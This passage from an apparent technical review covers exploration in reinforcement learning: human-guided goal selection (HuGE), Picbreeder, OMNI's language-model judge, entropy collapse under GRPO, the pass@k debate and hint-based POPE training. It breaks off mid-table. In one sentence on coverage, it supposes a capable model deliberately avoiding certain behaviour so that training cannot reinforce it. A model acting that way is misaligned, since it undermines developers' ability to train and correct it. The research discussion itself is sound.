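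In the main simulations, a program made the comparisons, using a distance function the researchers had written for each task. The simulations covered two navigation tasks and four in which a robot arm handles objects. The table shows each method's average final distance from the goal over four runs. Units differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | HuGE | Comparisons used as a reward | Distance function used as a reward | Relabelling without guidance |
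|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

The most informative column is the fourth, where PPO received the same distance function that produced HuGE's labels, but as a reward. PPO did well in both navigation tasks but made almost no progress with the blocks. So information that was too crude to serve as a reward there was still good enough to choose where to search. However, the two agents also learn in different ways, which may explain some of the gap.

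A more serious limitation is that the researchers compared HuGE with an unguided frontier search, similar to Go-Explore, only in the four rooms. The unguided search ended 0.13 from the goal there, and HuGE ended 0.02 from it. The harder tasks had no such comparison, so the results don't show how much the guidance adds on them. An agent that returned to rarely visited states without guidance might also have done better than PPO.

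For the kitchen task, 109 people living in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels in total, and an average session took less than two minutes. These annotators were unpaid acquaintances of the research team, and they first saw a video of a successful attempt. The agent learned faster from their labels than from the program's, perhaps because people noticed progress that the hand-written distance measure missed. It also did better than with about 1,670 labels from just four people, but the larger group gave more labels, so this doesn't show that a more varied group of annotators helped.

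Torne and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm on two tasks. Learning to pick up an object and put it in the right place took about 130 labels over 20 hours of training (an appendix gives 30 hours), and learning to draw the letter U took 150 labels over 6 hours. For each task, the robot started from five imperfect demonstrations.

Those five demonstrations could also supply comparisons without the annotator, because later states in a demonstration are usually closer to the goal. A drawing took 12 steps, which gives 78 pairs of states. That makes 390 possible comparisons across the five demonstrations, more than twice as many as the annotator made. The robot runs therefore show that combining demonstrations with the annotator's comparisons works, but not that 150 clicks alone are enough to teach a robot to draw.

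In an older method, Dynamical Distance Learning (DDL), the person picks the most promising state and the agent is sent there. In the four rooms, HuGE needed 40% fewer labels than DDL with feedback every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer with feedback every 500. At the 500-episode interval, three of the four DDL runs failed altogether. A state the person picked goes out of date once the agent has moved past it, whereas a learned distance can also rank states that nobody has looked at yet.

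Asking people for comparisons less often saved labels, but the agent needed more practice. This suits a simulator better than a robot, because practice is easier to get in a simulator. Asking for five comparisons at a time worked about as well as asking for a hundred, but asking for one at a time worked much worse.

### Does wrong guidance only slow the agent down?

Torne and colleagues claim that if the human feedback is wrong or missing, exploration suffers but the policy still converges to the optimal solution. This would be a strong advantage over a learned reward. The design gives some support for the claim, because the person's answers never enter the policy's training and so can't turn the wrong state into the goal. But the policy will converge to the optimal solution only if the agent also keeps searching in the right places, has enough time, and learns the best behaviour from whatever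 it finds.

The sampling rule meets the first condition in theory, because every reached state keeps some chance of selection. The size of that chance depends on the kind of mistake people make. If a fraction $q$ of annotators call the wrong state closer and the network fits their answers exactly, then with $\alpha = 1$ the agent starts from the wrong state $q/(1-q)$ times as often as from the right one. This ratio is 1.5 if 60% are wrong, which hardly matters, but 99 if 99% are wrong. Careless annotators mostly make the distances more similar, which brings the agent back towards an even search, but annotators who all share the same misconception can badly misdirect the search.

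A dead end near the goal could easily produce such a misconception. In the four-room task, the agent starts in the bottom right room and the goal is in the room directly above. No door connects these two rooms, so the agent has to go through the two rooms on the left. Someone who judges by straight-line distance would rate the top wall of the starting room as very close to the goal and the doorway on the left as far from it.

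Suppose the wall gets an estimated distance of 1, the middle of the room 2 and the doorway 5. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent searches from the doorway once in 76 tries instead of once in three, which is 25 times slower but still gets it there eventually. If the doorway's estimate is 20, the agent searches from it about once in 240 million tries. Convergence in the limit doesn't help in practice when a robot manages only a few hundred attempts a day. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.2 raises the rate to about once in 80 tries, but it also weakens the effect of good advice.

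The published tests mostly cover milder mistakes. When the researchers added random noise to the program's distances in the four rooms, the agent took longer but still succeeded. It also succeeded when they stopped updating the distance network partway through. Torné Villasevil (2023) reports in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, a thesis on an earlier version of the method, that the agent could reach the goal even with adversarial labels. These results are encouraging, but undirected search also eventually works in four small rooms, so a large maze with consistently misleading labels would be a much harder test.

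The agent must also be able to search usefully from the state it picked. When the robot was drawing, every wrong stroke stayed on the board, so random actions spoiled the picture and the researchers had to limit them to a few at a time.

The last condition, that the policy learns the best behaviour from its data, is the weakest. Relabelling treats any action that led somewhere as a good way to get there, which can be wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose door A leads forward 90% of the time and door B 50% of the time, and both otherwise lead back. If the agent first tries them equally often, 64% of the attempts that lead forward will have used A and 36% B. A policy that imitates these attempts picks A 64% of the time and gets forward 76% of the time, whereas always picking A would get it forward 90% of the time.

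More training doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the agent aims backwards, where B is the better door, in half of its later rollouts, and retrains on each new round. Some of those rollouts go forward by accident, and relabelling turns them into examples of how to go forward. The agent then picks A less often when it aims forward, 55% of the time in the next round and 48% in the one after.

In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove that this family of methods, including GCSL, can fail to converge to the best policy in a wide class of environments with random outcomes. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies a related weakness. GCSL relabels a failed attempt as a success at a different goal, but never uses the fact that the actions failed to reach the original one.

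The choice of where to search can also affect the policy through the data collected. Torne and colleagues found that if the agent lingered in one state, the extra records from that state could train the policy to stay there, so they cut such rollouts short. The claim is therefore reasonable for predictable tasks with a modest $\alpha$ and plenty of time. When outcomes are random, the policy may learn suboptimal behaviour even if every human label is correct.

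### Picbreeder

Judging closeness also assumes that the states on the way to a goal look closer to it, but an online experiment called Picbreeder suggests that they often don't. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes a website where people collaborated to breed pictures. Each picture comes from a small neural network that calculates the brightness of every point from its coordinates. The site shows a set of pictures, the user picks the ones they like, and the program randomly changes those networks to produce the next set. Users can publish a result, and anyone else can continue from it.

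Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users had produced almost 10,000 pictures after seven years. These included recognisable cars, butterflies and faces, although the site as a whole had no target. One of the best known pictures is a skull that emerged after 74 generations. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users kept them because they liked the pictures, not because they were looking for a skull.

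Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tested whether the same program could find these pictures again when given them as targets. They replaced the users with an automatic score for similarity to the target picture, increased the number of candidates per generation from 15 to 150, and allowed 30,000 generations. They ran the search 20 times for each of six targets.

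| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The lineage that led to the skull involved about 1,100 candidate pictures, while each failed run tried 4.5 million. Even the successful runs produced networks with two to four times as many parts as the originals, because the program had patched the picture together piece by piece.

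The similarity score compared pictures point by point, but Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate score would do even worse, because it would reject the doughnut and the dish more firmly. The same deception defeated the simulated robot when it tried to get closer to the exit of a maze. A person asked "which of these is closer to a skull?" might well have rejected the doughnut too.

The comparison is biased in Picbreeder's favour because the researchers chose the skull after somebody had found it. The 1,100 pictures are only those on the line that led to the skull. If each of the 10,000 published pictures took about 20 generations, users looked at about 3 million candidates in all, not far below the number in a single failed run. They also found some interesting pictures, rather than a particular one chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley note that people who come to the site wanting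 a specific picture tend to find it frustrating, and that even a human would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Following one's interest is a good way to discover things, but it does not guarantee reaching the one room in the corridor that holds the reward.

### Asking which differences matter

Picbreeder needs a person at every step. It takes less human effort to ask people what counts as different and let a program do the searching. This suits quality diversity algorithms, which sort behaviours into the cells of a grid and keep the best one found in each cell. A maze grid might have one cell for each region where the robot can end up. The program repeatedly takes a behaviour from the grid, changes it slightly and keeps the result if it fills an empty cell or is better than the behaviour already there.

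Somebody has to choose what the axes of the grid measure. In the novelty search experiments, the researchers chose the robot's final coordinates, which did much of the work. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the axes from people. A person sees three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A network places each solution at a point $z$, and if the person says the second is more similar, the loss is

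$$L = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two points and $m$ is a margin. With $m = 1$, distances of 2 to the similar solution and 1.5 to the other give a loss of 1.5. Once training has changed them to 1 and 2.5, the loss is zero.

In the corridor with the light switches, such judgements could teach the network axes that ignore the lights, so that all 1,024 light arrangements at a position share a cell. The people judging don't have to say which position is better. But a mistake about what matters can still keep the agent from finding the solution, as with the advice to ignore the lights.

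Ding and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm and on a maze with deceptive walls. A program made the similarity judgements, using the true positions. The table shows the share of the reachable area that each search covered over the whole run.

| Axes of the grid | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without feedback | 63% | 47% |
| Learned from judgements of early random solutions only | 63% | 38% |
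| Learned from judgements throughout the search | 77% | 51% |
| True positions, chosen by hand | 80% | 53% |

Judging only early solutions worked poorly because most of them were bad and they looked nothing like the later ones. Reward models need fresh comparisons for the same reason.

The researchers also used the method to generate varied pictures from a text prompt. During the search, a network trained on human similarity judgements gave feedback in place of people. Fifty people then compared the resulting pictures with the image generator's own highest-scoring ones. For prompts about a single thing, 67% of answers called the new set more diverse and 25% the generator's set, while 58% preferred the new set and 32% the generator's. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) developed the same idea independently and reports that its learned axes matched human requirements much better than axes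 learned from data alone.

### A language model in place of human interest

An agent in a rich environment can practise an endless number of tasks, and many of them are pointless. A common way to filter tasks is by learning progress, which favours those at which the agent's success rate is changing. This avoids tasks that are far too hard or already mastered, but it can still favour pointless ones, because an agent can make steady progress at collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four.

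In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) add a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. They argue that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that text should have learned the difference. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the model picks which others are worth learning. If it labels a task boring, OMNI divides the agent's chance of practising that task by 1,000, then rescales the chances for all tasks.

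They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring repetitions such as "collect 5 wood", and 1,023 tasks the agent could never complete. If all learnable tasks showed equal progress, the interesting ones would get 14% of the practice without the judge and over 99% with it.

| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned |
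|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The agent with the language-model judge also learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because the interesting tasks taught it skills that the boring ones also required. In these experiments, the judge affected only what the agent practised, and a separate reward showed whether the agent had succeeded. A wrong judgement would therefore waste practice without changing the goal of any task.

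The test was fairly easy for the judge, since the researchers had made the boring tasks by repeating the interesting ones. The judge also worked when the boring tasks were combinations or synonyms of interesting ones instead. Real judgements of interest are less clear-cut, as when a dull-looking picture of a doughnut turns out to be the ancestor of a picture of a skull.

In a simulated kitchen with unlimited tasks, GPT-4 also invented the tasks. The agent learned 13 of them, compared with 2 when it chose among randomly generated tasks by learning progress. Many of the random tasks were too hard, so the difference reflects the suitable difficulty of GPT-4's tasks as much as how interesting they were. GPT-4 also wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. An error in that code would change the goal itself, so guiding the search was no longer safely separate from defining success.

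Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a program optimises against it, and suggest correcting it with new human feedback. A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a model to write whole environments as code, then compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones to check that it is new in an interesting way.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of such a judge, a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users. Gemini 2.5, a Google model that can process images, chose which pictures to breed. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* presents the results, including a measure of how widely each collection spreads across the space of possible pictures.

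| Who chose the pictures | Visual spread |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 |
| Gemini, default setting | 0.614 |
| Gemini, remembering more of its past (setting 10) | 0.512 |
| Gemini, as 1,000 different agents | 0.665 |
| People on the original site | 0.681 |

With the default setting, the model's choices spread hardly more widely than random ones. A longer memory made the result worse in this case. In one run with a longer memory, all of the model's top-rated pictures were lids of soft-drink cans, each with a perfect score. Splitting the work among 1,000 agents brought the spread close to the human level.

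However, spread doesn't measure whether people would find the pictures interesting. The collection from the 1,000 agents also contained regions of fine, repetitive texture that many agents kept choosing. Earle and colleagues compare these regions to "fooling" images, which a network classifies with high confidence even though a person sees nothing recognisable in them.

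## Why language models stop finding new solutions

A language model starts reinforcement learning knowing far more than an untrained agent, so its first attempts at a problem are often sensible and sometimes right. But training tends to make its attempts more alike. Human preferences cause some of this narrowing, but it also happens when no person judges the answers.

### Training against an automatic checker

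When a problem has a definite answer, a program can check the model's answer. For a maths problem, it compares the final answer with the known solution. For code, it runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Yang and colleagues show how the usual terms of reinforcement learning apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, each new token is an action, and a complete answer is a rollout. Adding a given token to a given state always produces the same next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. To write a 1,000-token answer, the model chooses 1,000 times from about 150,000 tokens, although several may be acceptable each time.

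The main measure in this field is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@16 of 56% and a pass@128 of 99.9%. The average pass@k over a benchmark is the expected share of problems that the model solves within k attempts.

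### When every attempt fails

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO usually needs a second large network to estimate the baseline against which it judges an answer. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its group-relative advantage. If one answer in a group of eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125. The successful answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125, so training makes the tokens of the successful answer more likely and those of the others less likely. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the advantages to about 2.65 and −0.38.

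If all eight answers fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The model gets no update from that prompt. It doesn't even learn to avoid the eight failed answers, because GRPO only compares answers within the group and these were all equally bad. (A group in which every answer succeeds also gives no update.)

| Success rate per answer | Groups of eight with at least one success | Answers needed per such group |
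|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,004 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,004 |

The model therefore practises mainly on problems it can already solve some of the time. Larger groups of answers make a success on harder problems more likely. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 512 answers contains at least one success 40% of the time, but the model has to write 64 times as many answers as for a group of eight, and each answer is no more likely to succeed.

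NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* describes a method that samples more answers per prompt. Its training uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers that all succeed or all fail. NVIDIA reports that the share of groups passing this filter rose from 41% to 62%.

### Entropy collapse

Even the problems that do produce updates can stop the model from exploring, because the updates concentrate its probabilities on fewer outputs. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this by using reinforcement learning to train 11 base models, which had only learned to predict text, on maths and programming problems. They used no entropy bonus or other measure to keep the answers varied.

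Entropy fell steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero. In runs of 2,400 steps, an average of 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, those shares had reached 94% and over 93%, so the remaining two thirds of training achieved very little.

The researchers fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and the score $R$ on test problems with the curve

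$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the score is 23% at an entropy of 1, 34% at 0.5 and 40% at 0. The curve implies a ceiling of $b - a$, here 40%, which the model reaches when it has no entropy left. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't change the curve.

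The fit doesn't prove that losing entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned which answers are right should assign them higher probability, which lowers its entropy, and it may stop improving because it has run out of problems it can learn from. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers using other models or off-policy data saw different patterns.

The way entropy falls is better understood. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, prove that a small increase in one token's score raises the entropy if the token's probability $p$ satisfies

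$$p < e^{-H}$$

and lowers it if $p$ is above that threshold. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The entropy is 0.90 and the threshold 41%, so rewarding the first token narrows the model's choice, while rewarding either of the others widens it. Penalties have the opposite effect, so punishing a rare mistake also narrows the choice.

These effects would cancel out on average if rewards were unrelated to a token's probability, but a good base model's likely tokens tend to be the right ones. Some early narrowing is therefore just the model assigning more probability to its best guesses. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severe the collapse, the less closely a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

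The narrowing may also affect the parts of an answer where variety helps most. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checked its own work or wrote an unusual solution.

### Why a plain entropy bonus can fail

The usual remedy for narrowing is an entropy bonus, but it rewards nonsense as well as useful variety. Suppose a model gives two plausible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%. Changing both to 50% raises the entropy by 0.37. Spreading just 1% of the probability evenly over the other 150,000 tokens raises it by 0.17, almost half as much.

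Such tokens do more harm in longer answers, as the earlier experiment with number puzzles showed. Huang and colleagues found the same on MATH, a set of competition problems. A mild bonus helped when they limited answers to 512 tokens, but every bonus strength they tried lowered accuracy at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. Without the bonus, accuracy kept rising with the limit, reaching 57%.

Besides the two-token version of their method, Trust Region Entropy, the researchers tested one that considers only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 99%. If one token already has 99%, there is no bonus at that step.

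### Methods that preserve entropy

Cui and colleagues limit updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most, which are those with both a high probability and a high advantage. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of each update, while their KL-Cov method penalises the model for changing the probabilities of those with the largest effect.

verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of a training library, gives the results. Compared with GRPO, the methods improved the average score over several maths benchmarks by 2.0 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 6.4 for one with 32 billion. KL-Cov raised the larger model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 21.8% to 36.8%. That is a gain of four or five problems out of 30.

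The gains were smaller in a comparison by Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*. Their own method adjusts the model towards the distribution

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{A(y)/\eta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers, $A(y)$ the advantage of answer $y$, and $\eta$ sets how strongly advantages count. If two correct answers have probabilities of 6% and 2% and the same advantage, both grow by the same factor and stay at three to one. Ordinary training samples the more common answer more often and so reinforces it more often, which can increase its lead until the other disappears. In a bandit with 50 arms and three separate clusters of good ones, GRPO concentrated on a single arm, while LAD kept all three clusters.

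| Method | Average over six maths benchmarks | pass@16 on a code benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.3% | 51.3% |
| Entropy term added to the advantage | 38.1% | 50.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 38.3% | 52.0% |
| KL-Cov | 38.5% | 50.2% |
| LAD | 40.1% | 52.0% |

The second column measures how often a single attempt succeeds. The third hardly changes, so on this benchmark the methods barely increased the number of problems the model could solve within 16 attempts (pass@16). On an easier code benchmark, all the alternatives beat GRPO's pass@16 of 93% by 1 to 2.5 points.

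PPO and GRPO also slow the growth of rare tokens, because they discourage any round of updates from moving a token's probability outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. If the model keeps sampling a token and getting rewarded for it, the token needs 35 rounds at that upper limit to grow from 0.1% to 50%, but only 26 if the limit is 1.28. Raising only the upper limit therefore helps to preserve entropy, as *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows.

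They also found that common training software accidentally caused some of the collapse. It rounded the numbers used to calculate the change in probability, which made increases look larger than they were, so promising rare tokens hit the upper limit too soon. With numerical fixes alone, their model completed 79% and 71% of tasks in two test sets of AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Across training runs, a model's entropy throughout training predicted its performance better than its entropy at the end.

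*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind Exploratory Preference Optimization to GRPO, but its method discourages the usual answers of the model's previous version instead of those of the original reference model. The method beat the strongest alternatives by 1.0 to 1.3% on three familiar kinds of task and by 1.5% on five unfamiliar ones.

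### The argument that training only sharpens the base model

A model could become more accurate without becoming able to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is what current training with automatic checkers does. Their argument has four premises:

1. If a model solves a problem within a large but realistic number of attempts, the problem is within its abilities. Pass@k at large k therefore measures how many problems it can solve.
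2. Trained models do better than their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtake them as k grows.
3. The base models' extra successes are mostly real solutions rather than lucky guesses.
4. The trained models' solutions are ones that the base models could also have written.

Some researchers conclude that training helps a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve, and may even narrow that range.

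The evidence for the second premise covers mathematics, programming and problems with images, and the curves usually cross when k is in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

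A base model can overtake its trained version when both get more attempts at each problem. Suppose the base model solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts, while the trained model always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model scores 5% with one attempt per problem, overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts and reaches 99.9% at 128.

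To test the third premise, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass every test.

For the fourth premise, they compared which problems each model solved and found that the base model also solved nearly all the problems the trained model did. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. To the base model, the trained model's answers were about as predictable as the base model's own most predictable answers.

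The researchers contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate long answers written by a stronger one. A distilled model scored well above its base model at every k they tested. It had learned from another model's solutions, much as an agent learns from human demonstrations.

Lost entropy may explain only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choices random enough to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This doesn't show that preserving entropy during training would fail, because adding randomness after training doesn't necessarily bring back solutions that training has made very unlikely.

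### Objections to the argument

Pass@k can't distinguish a problem that a model never solves from one it solves very rarely. Suppose the trained model in the example solves the other 40 problems once in 10,000 attempts instead of never. Its pass@128 on them is only 1.3%, but its pass@100,000 is practically 100%. The curves would still cross, even though training had made some solutions much rarer without removing them.

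The same limitation affects claims that training has created a new ability. If a base model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would produce a correct answer with an astronomically large k, but reply that their base models succeed at realistic values such as 128 or 1,024. This is reasonable, but it means that whether a model "can solve" a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, the model has gained an ability for most practical purposes, even though the base model could have written the same solution.

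The perplexity evidence is weaker than the pass@k curves because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on a single token to which the base model assigns a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 1.4%, so perplexity could easily fail to reveal a step that the base model would almost never produce.

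Another objection is that training can produce solutions that are new in practice by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a problem resembles the 30-step corridor and the base model gets each step right half the time. It then has a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it solves the problem in 21% of attempts. Benchmarks on which the base model already succeeds within a few hundred attempts can't test this well. A better test would be to train a model on short problems and evaluate it on longer ones that its base model practically never solves.

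Training may also have been too short. NVIDIA's researchers reported that their method ProRL, which trains for many more steps, could expand the range of problems a model can solve. Longer training can therefore weaken Yue and colleagues' conclusion. But the researchers also reported that the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stalled or got worse. In response, they developed the method with larger groups.

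The order of the problems may also matter, because a curriculum can give a model practice on the steps it needs for harder problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues, as its title indicates. The dispute was still open in mid-2026.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result. Cui and colleagues likewise attribute the ceiling to lost entropy rather than to a limit of reinforcement learning itself. The evidence suggests that ordinary training often narrows the range of solutions a model finds within a few hundred attempts, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning can never help a model find new ones.

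### How the base model limits the cost of exploration

Whichever side is right, the cost of exploration depends on how likely the base model is to write a good answer. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies this role of the base model. The relevant property is coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to the answers that the best policy would give. One way to measure it is

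$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and a lower $C$ means better coverage. If there is one correct answer and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, $C$ is a million. If there are 1,000 correct answers that are each equally rare, the best policy can divide its probability among them, and $C$ falls to 1,000.

In both cases, the base model succeeds with probability $1/C$ per attempt, so the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is at most $n/C$. A method that only samples from the base model therefore needs at least $C/2$ attempts for an even chance of success.

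Intermediate successes during training can improve coverage, but coverage falls when the model's answers become less varied. If training on other problems lowers the probability of a good answer from 1% to 0.01%, the model needs an average of 10,000 attempts to find one instead of 100, and the share of groups of eight attempts that are useful for training falls from 7.7% to 0.08%. A capable model might also deliberately avoid certain behaviour, which training then couldn't reinforce.

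The number of attempts needed also depends on what the checker rewards and where the model starts. In the 30-step problem, a checker that confirmed each step before the model tried the next would reduce the search to about 60 attempts at single steps. If the model were instead given the first 20 correct steps, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

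## Hints, partial solutions and written feedback for language models

When every answer in a group fails, a language model needs information from outside the group to make progress. For many maths problems, a written solution can provide this information. A developer can train the model to copy the solution, or put part of it in the model's input as a hint and train the model only on what it writes next.

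These two uses have different objectives. If $x$ is the problem and $z$ the written solution, copying raises the probability of every token in the solution:

$$\max_\pi \sum_t \log \pi(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

With a hint, the model reads the first $i$ tokens of the solution, writes the rest of the answer $y$ itself, and learns from the reward $r$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,z_{1:i})}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

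Suppose the solution contains a token to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million. If the model is trained to copy the solution, its loss on that token is 13.8, compared with 0.7 on a token with a probability of 50%, so training pushes it towards wording it would hardly ever choose. If the token is in a hint instead, the model can use it without having to produce it.

### Remedies that failed on hard problems

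*POPE*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a method of training with hints, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE). The researchers first tested whether simpler remedies would work. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. It solved fewer than half of the problems in a common training set of about 17,000 maths problems when given 32 attempts at each. The researchers selected 256 hard problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

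The model could still solve some of these problems. When the researchers tested it again before training, 0.57% of its attempts succeeded, so ordinary reinforcement learning had a few successes to learn from. A problem with exactly that success rate has a 48% chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts.

An entropy bonus didn't increase the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. Entropy rose out of control early in training and stayed that way.

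The researchers then loosened the limit on how quickly a rare token's probability can grow, a change that had helped to prevent entropy collapse in other experiments. Here it also made entropy explode, and the model didn't solve more problems. They explain that a correct answer to a hard problem contains some very unlikely tokens, often words such as "Wait" that begin a change of direction. A single update makes these tokens more likely, but is too small to teach the model the whole answer. The model therefore becomes less sure of its usual reasoning without learning the new reasoning, and the effect builds up over many updates.

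Rewarding pass@k directly also failed. This objective gives wrong answers part of the credit for a success elsewhere in the group, so that the model keeps its attempts varied. In a group of eight with one success, the version they used gives each wrong answer

$$\frac{k-1}{7}$$

of the correct answer's reward. That is nothing for k = 1 and 43% for k = 4. For k = 8, all eight answers get the same reward, so the model gets no update even though it solved the problem. If no answer succeeds, the reward is zero for any k. In the experiments, a larger k led to fewer solved problems and a lower pass@1.

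Finally, the researchers added 256 easier problems, which the untrained model solved about 30% of the time, hoping the model would learn skills it could combine to solve the hard ones. Performance on the hard problems improved faster at first but levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Adding problems that the model already solved 60% of the time led to even worse results.

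They attribute this to ray interference, in which progress on tasks that already bring reward holds back progress on the others. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem was less harmful, though the researchers' descriptions conflict on whether it slightly helped or still slowed learning.

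### Choosing the shortest useful hint

POPE needs a written solution for each hard problem. Most of these solutions came from people, although the researchers also show one written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prepared the training problems as follows:

1. They cut each solution at evenly spaced points and tested the openings on the untrained model.
2. They chose the shortest opening from which the model reached the correct answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
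3. They added an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stopped.
4. They trained on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions, without ever training the model to reproduce the hint.

A longer hint would bring rewards more often but leave less to learn. In the 30-step corridor, an agent that starts after 27 correct doors succeeds once in eight tries on average, so 66% of groups of eight tries contain at least one success. If it started after 29 doors, nearly every group would contain a success, but the agent would learn only the last door.

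### What the hints achieved

The table shows results without hints at test time. The hard problems are the ones the model trained on, whereas AIME and HMMT are maths competitions.

| Training | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
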